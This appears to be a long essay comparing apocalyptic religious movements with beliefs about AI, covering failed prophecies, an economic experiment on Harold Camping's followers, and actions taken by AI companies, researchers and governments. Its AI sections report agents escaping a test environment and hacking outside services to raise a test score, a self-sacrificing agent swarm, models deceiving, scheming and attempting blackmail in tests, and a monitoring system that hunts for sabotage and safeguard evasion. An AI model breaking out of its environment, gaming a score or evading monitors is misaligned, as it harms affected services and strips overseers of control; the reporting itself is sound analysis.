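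Kelly may well be right, but "fatal" implies that the failed prophecy caused the group's end, and small religious groups often break up early anyway. He cites a historian of the UFO scene who found that local saucer clubs formed and dissolved, some within months, because of quarrels over personalities and status. Measuring the effect of a failed date would require comparing groups that set a date with similar groups that didn't, and none of these studies does so.

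Some groups shrink but survive. Leland Jensen led a breakaway Baha'i sect in Montana that expected a nuclear war in 1980 to kill a third of humanity within an hour. In a 1983 study that Kelly cites, the sociologist Robert Balch and colleagues found that the failed prediction left the group smaller, less convinced and less enthusiastic. Yet Jensen kept making predictions, and by 1995 he had set twenty dates for Armageddon or lesser disasters.

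The Jehovah's Witnesses recovered completely from the disappointment of 1975. From 1966 their publications taught that 6,000 years of human history would end in the autumn of that year. They dated the creation of Adam to 4026 BC, which is 6,000 years before 1975 because there was no year zero. The leaders stopped short of promising Armageddon for that year, but many members expected it, and some sold their homes to spend the remaining time preaching. Kelly reports that a study of Dutch Witnesses found that the disappointment harmed recruiting, and that an earlier review of the movement's previous failed dates reached the same conclusion. The number of Witnesses worldwide dipped for a couple of years in the late 1970s, then began to grow again, and there are now about nine million active Witnesses.

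To explain the difference, Kelly argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that groups do better when their prophecy comes from a source many people already accept, such as the Bible, than when it comes from a leader's private revelations. A Witness could decide that the leaders had misread the Bible and still trust it, whereas Martin's followers had only Martin's word to rely on. But even the groups that relied on the Bible generally lost members or enthusiasm after a failed date, and many of the others disappeared.

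### Five dollars now or five hundred later

Harold Camping's prediction for 2011 gave four economists a chance to test whether people who announce the end of the world fully believe it, which sceptics sometimes doubt. Camping ran Family Radio, a Christian network with 164 stations and relays in the United States. He had calculated from the Bible that God would take the saved up to heaven on 21 May 2011. Everyone else would suffer on a ruined earth until 21 October, when God would destroy it. He dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and believed the end would follow 7,000 years later. Camping had once suggested September 1994, without claiming to be certain, but this time he said there was "no longer any question". Family Radio spent tens of millions of dollars on publicity, including 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries.

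If Camping was right, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May, whether in heaven or on earth. In *The Economics of Faith* (2012), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues used this to measure belief in his prediction. Shortly before the date, they set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, and another outside a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. The Adventists, who also expect the end but no longer set dates for it, served as a comparison group.

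Each person saw a sheet with 50 amounts, from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. One coin toss, or four, then decided whether their choices would count. If they did, a researcher drew one of the 50 amounts from a bag. Someone who had circled that amount received a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead, and anyone else received a $5 cheque they could cash at once. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, because someone who preferred $50 in June could gain nothing by leaving it uncircled and might receive $5 instead.

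| | Family Radio | Adventists |
|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 23 | 29 |
| Median smallest amount accepted | $500 | $7 |
| Average smallest amount accepted | $487 | about $20 |

In the table, $500 means that a person refused the later money, whatever the amount. Only one of the 23 Family Radio followers would accept as little as $200.

The refusals show roughly how probable the followers thought it was that life would go on. The typical Adventist treated $7 in four weeks as worth $5 now, so for someone who expects the world to continue, a later dollar is worth about 5/7 of a present one. Let p be the probability that the world continues. A person who finds $500 later just as good as $5 now must satisfy

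5 = (5/7) × p × 500

which gives p = 7/500, or 1.4%. Someone who turns down even the $500 must think that the chance is lower still. Augenblick and colleagues therefore put the typical follower's belief in the prophecy at 98.6% or more, which fits what the followers said when nothing was at stake.

Confusion or distrust of a researcher's post-dated cheque is unlikely to explain these answers, because the Adventists were given the same sheet and offered the same cheques. The followers also chose in private, so they were not showing off to one another. The stakes were small, though. Someone willing to take anything above $5 could expect about $79 if the sheet counted. Half the sheets had a 50% chance of counting, so a believer who refused gave up about $37 on average. The others had a 6% chance, and refusing cost less than $5. The followers refused just as firmly in both cases, but with 23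 people the economists could have missed a modest difference. It is unknown whether the followers would also have refused a much larger sum, such as $50,000.

The figure of 98.6% also depends on the followers caring only about the money. A follower might have thought the prophecy 80% likely but also believed that God would judge him for doubting. Circling $500 might then have felt like betting against his salvation, and he would have refused it as readily as someone who was certain. This is consistent with the economists' model, in which people who expect heaven to reward complete faith may choose to believe completely. The experiment is better evidence that the followers were ready to act as if the prophecy were certain than that they had no private doubts.

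Believers also acted on the prediction outside the experiment. Newspapers reported that some were spending their savings or closing their businesses, and several participants told the researchers they were making similar decisions.

### After 21 May

Camping had said that the event would begin at sunset in the time zone that includes New Zealand and then travel round the world. Augenblick and colleagues collected 1,538 posts from a message board where his followers discussed the prophecy. The board went quiet around the appointed hour. Two hours later the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that the right time was midnight in Jerusalem, and eight posts endorsing it soon followed. After midnight passed in Jerusalem, someone pointed out that the new time hadn't allowed for daylight saving.

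The guesses continued for two days, each slightly later than the last, until Camping made an announcement on 23 May. He said that a "spiritual judgment" had taken place and that the physical end would still come on 21 October. Melton had described this kind of reinterpretation, but Camping also kept a dated prediction that could be proved wrong. October passed as well, and in March 2012 he apologised to his listeners.

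For those few days Camping's followers did roughly what Festinger would have predicted, except that they didn't recruit anyone. They looked for any reading of the prophecy that would let them keep believing it. But as far as the economists could tell, they never met in public again after 21 May.

Family Radio survived, but its net assets had fallen 78%, from $135 million to $29.2 million. The advertising campaign must account for a good part of that loss. The network still had its stations and could ask listeners for more money, but followers who had closed a business or emptied a savings account had to start again. Nobody seems to have added up what they lost.

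## What people have done because they think AI makes this century decisive

People who think AI will determine humanity's long-run future have acted on that belief in different ways. Some founded companies to build it, others want the law to slow those companies down, and a few have resigned from them in protest. Most of this has happened in about the last ten years, and much of it since July 2026, so any judgment of the results is preliminary.

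### Building it first

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing powerful AI. He thought that if it was coming anyway, someone other than Google should develop it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December. Szilard had reasoned similarly about Germany and the atomic bomb, but Germany never came close to building one, whereas Google already owned one of the leading AI laboratories.

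Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before he and some colleagues left to found Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the chance that AI leads to disaster depends on who builds it and how, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He thinks a careful company can publish safety techniques for others to copy, and can attract staff because it is careful. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few such messages, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice, a process he calls a "Race to the Top".

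The method works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei admits that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He still thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy, but his main evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and nobody knows what rivals would have done if Anthropic had never existed. Some of the record also counts against him. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, according to The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads its research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend (alignment), conceded in September that the company has no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

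Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the competition. When Karpf wrote, the company was preparing to sell shares and talking about a market worth $30 trillion. That gives Amodei a strong financial reason to believe the world is safer with Anthropic in front, though it doesn't make him insincere. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, observes that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally.

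Some critics blame the race to build AI partly on the people who warned about it. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, met their first major investor, Peter Thiel, through a conference held by the group now called MIRI, which already feared that AI could destroy humanity. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype engineer who shared that fear, was another early investor. In 2023 Altman wrote that MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AI, partly by influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was writing about a critic, so his claim may be less reliable than the evidence of the early investments, which are documented.

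These warnings probably made the race start sooner, but they are much less likely to have caused it. By 2013 neural networks were already beating older methods at recognising images and speech, and Google was hiring the people who had made them work. Without the warnings, different companies would have competed, and the race might have started a few years later.

Even if AI does not make this century decisive, building it will have produced useful software and perhaps new medicines. Building AI does the most harm if the belief is true. If powerful AI can escape human control, nobody will be able to erase the knowledge of how to build it.

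### Safety research

In 2017 a group at OpenAI and DeepMind that included Amodei published a way to train an AI system on human judgements. People picked the better of two short clips of the system's behaviour, and a second program learned to predict their choices. The system then learned to act in ways the program predicted people would prefer. Several of the researchers wanted a way to control much more powerful machines. The method later helped turn language models into assistants such as ChatGPT that follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests.

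This research was clearly useful whether or not AI ever threatens humanity. If AI does threaten humanity, the research's overall value is harder to judge, because a model that follows instructions is also much easier to sell, and ChatGPT's success drew a great deal of money into the AI race.

Newer safety work has less commercial appeal. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's model training and tests. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment and pass anything suspicious to slower, more expensive automated investigators, which look for theft, sabotage or attempts to defeat the safeguards. If the system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates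 that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the work being monitored.

Any company that lets software act on its own network would want something like this, so it is a robust action, like the missile-warning centre that the United States and Russia shared for Y2K. But nobody yet knows whether such methods would contain a system much more capable than the people and programs monitoring it.

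### Slowing down

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of a closed test environment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally".

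OpenAI immediately stopped running its strongest models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it planned to release. The pause lasted two weeks and was made partly because early evidence suggested that an upcoming model called Astra might be capable of critically dangerous cyberattacks. The company said that its security work had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

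OpenAI's agents escaped again in September. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the improvements made after the first escape were insufficient. *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI's November account, dates the second pause from 20 September to 1 October. Both pauses were easy to reverse and gave engineers time to fix faults that would have mattered even to someone who expects nothing remarkable from AI. They were also short, and OpenAI alone decided when they ended.

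A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do, even if all would prefer that everyone slow down. The physicists who tried to keep fission results secret in 1939 faced the same problem when Joliot-Curie refused to join them. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. Senior executives were among the signers (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI itself said, in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that "at some point in the future" AI might be advancing so fast that the world would need to pace it.

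On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for an immediate slowdown in AI progress, for two reasons. First, AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, the Hugging Face attack had shown him a swarm of agents whose members sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, a prediction that can be checked by September 2027. Within nine hours, the heads of the four largest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

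Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense when campaigners first asked for one in 2023. He argues that the models of the time couldn't deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so studying their alignment was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. He may be right about the research, but a pause could also have given governments time to train inspectors and write laws, which didn't require a dangerous model to study.

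His November essay outlines legislation that would require companies to assess risks and submit to audits, with outside evaluators working inside them. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the government could also block training or a release, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, according to *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

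The waiting period would matter most if AI really were speeding up its own development. Suppose one generation of models takes 12 months to build, the next takes six, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. Ten generations would then take

12 + 6 + 3 + … ≈ 24 months

and the last five would arrive within about three weeks, far too fast for anyone to examine them. If developers had to wait three months between generations, the nine waits would add 27 months, and people would have at least three months with each model before it helped to build another. If each generation took two years anyway, the same rule would lengthen the process by only about an eighth.

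Waiting could also lead to deaths. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose that AI-designed medicine would eventually prevent 2 million deaths a year. Each 90-day delay would then lead to about 490,000 more deaths, which nobody could undo if the danger proved imaginary. With about 8.2 billion people alive, nine such delays would be expected to save more lives than they lost if together they reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 1,850. Someone who takes extinction seriously at all will think the delays worthwhile, but only if they actually make AI safer. They might instead help a less careful developer take the lead.

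Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. In September they introduced a bill that would pause advanced AI development and ban AI that surpasses humans or shows listed warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's definitions would cover existing products. Amodei opposes a general pause because he thinks authoritarian governments would keep building AI and people would lose its benefits.

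David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Audits and evaluators cost about the same regardless of how many customers a model has, so a large company with one family of models can afford them more easily than a firm selling many small custom ones. This is a good reason to apply the rules only to the largest models. But regulatory capture doesn't explain why Anthropic recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, as VandeHei and Allen report, because the delay hurts Anthropic and burdens no competitor.

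Sacks's own answer is for the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, and for courts to make them pay when their products do harm. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, notes that strict European product liability rules take effect on 9 December 2026. Liability works for damage that a company can pay for afterwards, including most hacking. It gives much weaker protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the company or kill the people who might sue.

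| Measure | What it asks for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Government help in building the means to slow down | More than 1,200 signers, no law |
| OpenAI's pauses | A temporary halt to some of its own training | Both over |
| Sanders–Casar bill | A ban on superintelligent AI and a pause in advanced development | Introduced, not passed |
| White House accord of 29 September | Voluntary self-policing by the companies | Outside auditors due by 31 December |
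| Amodei's November outline | Audits, evaluators, a waiting period, power to block training | No bill; Anthropic follows parts of it |

Reuters reported the deadline for auditors on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals have met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, so it is too early to say that the campaign for a law has failed.

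### Leaving

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic looking for a more cautious company. He worked on pre-training, the stage when a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote that both companies were "racing straight to superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) puts the audience for his posts at 100 million. Hubinger replied that he agreed, but stayed at Anthropic.

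The closest earlier case is Joseph Rotblat, who promised not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving Los Alamos, whereas Coxon could explain the decision publicly. Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown four days later. Coxon may have hastened the essay without causing it, since Amodei gave other reasons for it and more than a thousand AI industry employees had signed the July letter before Coxon resigned.

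In October Bengio urged others to follow. He had dismissed warnings about AI for years because, he says, he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he argues that safety teams do not slow the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicts with their employers' aim of making the next model easier to ship. He quotes Coxon, who says many colleagues stay because they have accepted that the race will happen whatever they do, so they try to make their own part of it as safe as possible.

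Bengio grants that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders, and this is the best reason to stay. If all the worried staff at a company resign, the people who worry least will make the decisions. Staff can also object before a model is trained, whereas outsiders may not know that it exists. But a researcher who stays to make AI safer may also make it sell better, and nobody can easily measure which effect is larger.

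Amodei's account of recruiting implies that people who leave a company have more influence than Bengio claims. If companies change their practices when a few candidates turn them down and explain why, they should also notice when experienced researchers quit and explain why. The effect will depend on whether the company can replace them with equally good people.

Joe Benton took a middle course when he left Anthropic's safety team in August to join METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety. Amodei's plan would put evaluators from groups such as METR inside the companies with access like an employee's, so Benton could regain much of the knowledge he gave up by leaving, while answering to METR rather than Anthropic. Independent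 testing would be worth having even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. A skilled researcher can also recover fairly easily from resigning, although it costs a good salary and perhaps a stake in the company.

### International control

In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a body called MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium. It alone would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. The proposal follows the logic of the Acheson–Lilienthal plan for atomic energy, because any large training run outside the consortium would be proof of a violation.

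Bengio also wants controls like those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that AI companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe but offer "no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). Altman and Amodei also spoke, and Bengio says their speeches were very similar to his. He compares the meeting to 1946, when Baruch presented his plan to the UN and neither side would leave the nuclear arms race first.

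Amodei's position resembles Baruch's in one respect. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety but keep the export controls that deny it the best American chips. China could object, as the Soviet Union did, that it is being asked to accept limits while its rival keeps the advantage. Amodei would reply that an authoritarian government can't be trusted with the lead. Both concerns are reasonable, which is a large part of why agreement is difficult.

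Governments have so far agreed on measures that fall well short of controlling AI. The United States and China have announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in November, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. The White House accord binds no other country. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, has endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI, but no such pact exists.

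A hotline is worth having whether or not AI makes this century decisive, because two nuclear powers should be able to explain a software accident to each other. An authority like MAGIC would be much riskier. It could end the race if the danger were real, but if the danger were exaggerated, it would give one organisation a monopoly that its members might be reluctant to give up.

### Warning the public

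In May 2023 Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Bengio and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement that began, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Several of them ran companies that were racing to build the technology they warned about. The atomic scientists had also tried to frighten people into demanding controls, but they had already built the bomb, and most had no commercial plans for it.

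Critics complained that talk of extinction would distract people from harms AI was already causing, such as discrimination and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people, they showed some participants headlines warning of an AI catastrophe and others headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Every group worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, so they provide little evidence about the effects of years of campaigning.

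The audience for Coxon's posts shows that the public campaign has reached people, but its effect on policy is less clear. VandeHei and Allen point out that eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, the United States had no new AI laws and no real enforcement. Sacks told CBS News that the fear was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

Frightened officials could also decide to build faster. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and argued that the American government should take charge of building it before China did. An official who fully believed a warning about extinction could find this argument more persuasive than the case for a treaty, much as many Americans in 1950 wanted the hydrogen bomb because they feared a Soviet one. Nobody yet knows which way the AI campaign will push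 governments. If the campaigners turn out to be wrong, they will also have trouble getting people to listen next time.

### Money and private life

Donors who think the next few years matter most have a reason to spend now, as MacAskill's comparison of giving and investing implies. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky co-founded, committed $30 million to OpenAI over three years, mainly to gain influence over how it handled safety. Karnofsky joined the board. OpenAI later became one of the leading competitors in the AI race. The grant was small beside what OpenAI later raised, so it may have changed little. But it can't be taken back, and it is hard to show that the influence was worth the money.

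Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, has secured CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany to build AI that is safe by design. If he is wrong, taxpayers who don't share his fears will bear the cost, though they may still get trustworthy software. The project is too new to judge.

Several well-known people who predict an AI apocalypse have changed their lives a great deal. Bengio gave up the research direction that had made him famous, and Coxon gave up his job. *No one truly believes in God ... or the Singularity* (2026), a blog post, claims instead that everyone making such predictions lives as they did five, ten or twenty years ago. If this were true, it would be a good reason to doubt that they mean what they say.

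Some have also stopped planning for old age. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, told *The Atlantic* in 2025 that he doesn't put money into a retirement account because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a similar reason. Daniel Ellsberg, who made the same choice at RAND, lived to be 92. *Forbes* reported the same year that Alice Blair had left the Massachusetts Institute of Technology because she feared AI might kill her before she graduated. She went to work at the Center for AI Safety. Blair could return to her studies much more easily than someone could make up for decades of missed saving.

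These people are the ones journalists wanted to write about, so they cannot show how the typical believer lives. Many probably do live much as before, and for most of them that is consistent with what they believe. Hubinger, for example, has put the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, which still leaves a large chance that he will need a pension. Money that earns 5% a year after inflation grows about 4.3-fold in 30 years. A 10% chance that nobody will be alive to spend it cuts the expected growth to

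0.9 × 4.3 ≈ 3.9

so saving is still worthwhile. Only someone close to certain of disaster, as Camping's followers were, should give up saving altogether.

Believing that AI will transform the economy doesn't settle whether to save money. Savings may be unnecessary if machines make everything cheap, but they could matter more than ever if machines take people's jobs while the owners of companies grow rich. Aschenbrenner acted on the second possibility by starting an investment fund to profit from the change he predicts. For an ordinary worker who is unsure, continuing to save is the safer choice.

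### People who expect slower change

The economist and AI researcher Ege Erdil thinks AI will eventually automate all work, but probably not soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of a runaway acceleration that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He has argued that AI can't speed up its own development very far just by thinking more, because progress also depends on experiments, computing power and the gradual spread of AI through the economy.

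Someone who expects slower change has much less reason to drop out of university or spend an endowment in three years. Training officials and teaching school pupils, which Forethought considered useful mainly if powerful AI arrives later, would have time to produce results. Erdil himself drew a different conclusion and in 2025 co-founded Mechanize, which makes practice environments for AI agents and aims to automate the whole economy. He thinks the gains would be enormous and the dangers are less urgent, so expecting slower change doesn't make him want to slow AI down.

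If models improve as gradually as Erdil expects, a waiting period of 90 days between generations would delay them only slightly. In the runaway case, to which he gives a one-in-five chance, those 90 days could be most of the time anyone had to examine the models. Giving the government power to block training would be harder to justify to him, because officials could use that power for years even if nothing had gone wrong.

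## Where the comparison with apocalyptic religion holds and where it fails

Critics often say that the fear of AI is an old religion in new words, and much of the comparison is accurate. The Millerites expected fire and then a perfect world, and some people in AI expect machines that will either kill everyone or end disease and death. But it doesn't follow that people who dread AI are probably as mistaken as the Millerites were.

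### The case for the likeness

The best-known scholarly version of this comparison is Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). Geraci, who studies religion, found three themes in early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: the faithful felt like strangers in this world, longed for a heavenly one, and expected God to give them purified bodies to live in it. He found the same themes in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men complained that people learn slowly, forget quickly and die, and both looked forward to a virtual world where copies of human minds would live for ever as software. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Geraci adds that they thought evolution made this inevitable and expected to bring back the dead as simulations. Kurzweil called the work a "spiritual quest".

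Moravec and Kurzweil were optimists, but the essayist Ruby Thelot extends the comparison to people who fear AI. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) describes six steps that most millenarian stories share and finds all of them in talk about AI. The table's right-hand column applies the same steps to *One World or None*.

| Step | AI, according to Thelot | The atomic scientists in 1946 |
|---|---|---|
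| Soiled state | Flawed bodies and minds | Rival nations with armies |
| Prophecy | AI will free people from their bodies | Nations must unite or perish |
| Tribulation | Lost jobs and social upheaval | An arms race |
| Existential risk | A superintelligence that doesn't share human values | Atomic war |
| Intervention | Researchers learn to control it | A world authority abolishes war |
| Utopia | Abundance and digital immortality | Lasting peace |

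Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

There are social parallels too. Mechanize, the start-up Ege Erdil co-founded, published an attack on the warnings about AI, and an online commenter called S.K. reprinted it with objections. Mechanize observes that people who fear AI have no single text they all accept but do have a central figure, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Miller's movement also formed around one man, and its members left their crops unharvested, much as some people who fear AI have given up degrees and pensions.

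In their book *The AI Con*, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna say they think talk of doom helps to sell AI, because a machine that could destroy the world seems worth investing in. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes their line "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster." Bender and Hanna accept that some people who sign public warnings are sincere, but they name Elon Musk and Sam Altman among those who profit. The article also cites a recent Super Bowl advertisement in which Amazon, evidently not expecting to put customers off, showed its assistant, Alexa+, killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways.

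The charge fits some people much better than others. Bender and Hanna say that nearly all "doomers" think AI development does more good than harm, but Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bengio is urging researchers to leave the leading companies. A warning can also be both profitable and true, as when a locksmith warns about burglars. The charge is also hard to combine with the religious comparison, because a swindler doesn't believe his own story and the Millerites plainly did.

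### Four claims in one comparison

People who compare the fear of AI with religion may be claiming that those who fear AI tell the same story as religious believers, that they inherited it from religion, that it attracts them for the same psychological reasons, or that they are wrong, as the believers were. Critics often give evidence for one of the first three claims and then assume the fourth.

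Thelot makes a good case that the story is the same. But the atomic scientists told it too, and they were right about how soon the bomb would spread, but wrong about how soon a war would follow. Thelot gives scientists diverting an asteroid as a modern example of the rescue, and asteroids do sometimes hit the earth. If true and false warnings both follow these six steps, we can't use them to judge whether a new warning is true.

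Geraci mainly argues that Western ideas about robots grew out of Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. He uses Japan to show that other ideas were possible. Shinto priests there performed rituals when factories installed their first industrial robots, and popular writers on robotics drew on Buddhism. This is decent evidence that religion shapes what people expect from machines, though Japan differs from the West in many other ways.

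Even if Geraci is right, people can get a correct idea from an unreliable source. In 1932 Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors set up a world government. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. The novel may well have helped him think of it, but only experiments could show whether it would work. Geraci doesn't claim otherwise. He writes that the promises of Moravec and Kurzweil matter "whether or not they are plausible", because they influence how the public and governments think about robots.

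The psychological claim has supporters within the field. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial tendencies in responses to apocalyptic threats*, argued that hopes of a perfect world and fears of total ruin can make people fatalistic, or lead them to overestimate or underestimate catastrophic risks. His essay appeared in a collection co-edited by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose later book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of AI. Hughes wanted people to know about these biases so that they could judge the risks better, which assumes that some of the risks are real.

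In a survey by the psychologist Matthew Billet and colleagues, nearly a third of the 1,409 Americans in the main sample thought the world would end within their lifetime, according to UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe*. Each person answered questions about one kind of global danger, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that people who thought the end was near saw these dangers as more severe and were readier to accept extreme measures, such as martial law. People who expected God to bring the end were less willing to support such measures. The survey can't show what caused these attitudes, and because it asked the general public, it is weak evidence about AI researchers. Still, it suggests that religious and secular believers share a sense of urgency, while their wish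 to prevent the disaster depends on who they think will cause it.

To get from any of this to the conclusion that the warnings are false, a critic would need to show that true warnings seldom look like this. Suppose that you gave the danger from AI a 10% chance of being real before you noticed the likeness. Suppose also that 80% of false warnings about a global catastrophe follow Thelot's pattern, and 60% of true ones do. Noticing the likeness should then lower your estimate to

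0.1 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 7.7%

If only 10% of true warnings followed the pattern, the estimate would fall to about 1.4%. Nobody has measured either share. But a large share of true warnings probably follow the pattern, because anyone who warns of a global catastrophe and proposes a way out has to describe a danger, hard times and a rescue.

A critic could also try to show that people would fear AI whatever the evidence was. Their fear would then not be evidence about AI either way. AI could still be dangerous, and we would have to look for other evidence to find out.

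*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, compares warnings about AI with warnings about the climate. One review examined 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000. All of them correctly predicted warming, and ten got the rate about right. AI researchers had a much worse record. A British government report of 1973 found them disappointed with the field's previous 25 years, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which began in the early 1980s and cost $850 million, had achieved little when it ended in 1992.

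This argument is stronger than Thelot's because it relies on predictions that people have checked. Its strength doesn't depend on the comparison between AI and religion. It needs newer evidence, though, because a field that promised too much in 1973 may be doing better now.

### Revelation and mechanism

Nongqawuse said she heard her prophecy from two dead men, and Dorothy Martin said she wrote down messages from beings in space. No one else could question these sources. Miller's reasoning was easier to check, since anyone with a Bible could repeat his calculations, but no observation could show that a day in the Book of Daniel meant a year.

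People who fear AI describe a mechanism instead. Dario Amodei describes the usual version in a January 2026 essay. Developers train a model on many kinds of tasks, from writing software to designing drugs, and having more power helps with nearly all of them. The model may therefore learn to seek power in general, and may keep doing so at people's expense once it is strong enough.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls this a vague argument that its supporters mistake for proof. Anthropic's researchers have found that models pick up many humanlike motives from the text they learn from, so a model need not pursue one goal single-mindedly. A looser argument worries him more. AI companies have already seen models deceive, scheme and attempt blackmail, mostly in tests. Some of these behaviours may become more persistent as models improve, and some of the persistent ones may be destructive.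 Experimenters can test for both persistence and destructiveness, and Amodei's objections show that people who fear AI can reject a popular argument for their own conclusion.

Yudkowsky and Soares's version is harder to test. They say a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its real aims, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Mechanize replies that one could equally suspect a colleague who brings biscuits to the office of planning to poison everyone. S.K. answers that no present model could survive without people or take over the world, so a hostile one would gain nothing by attacking now.

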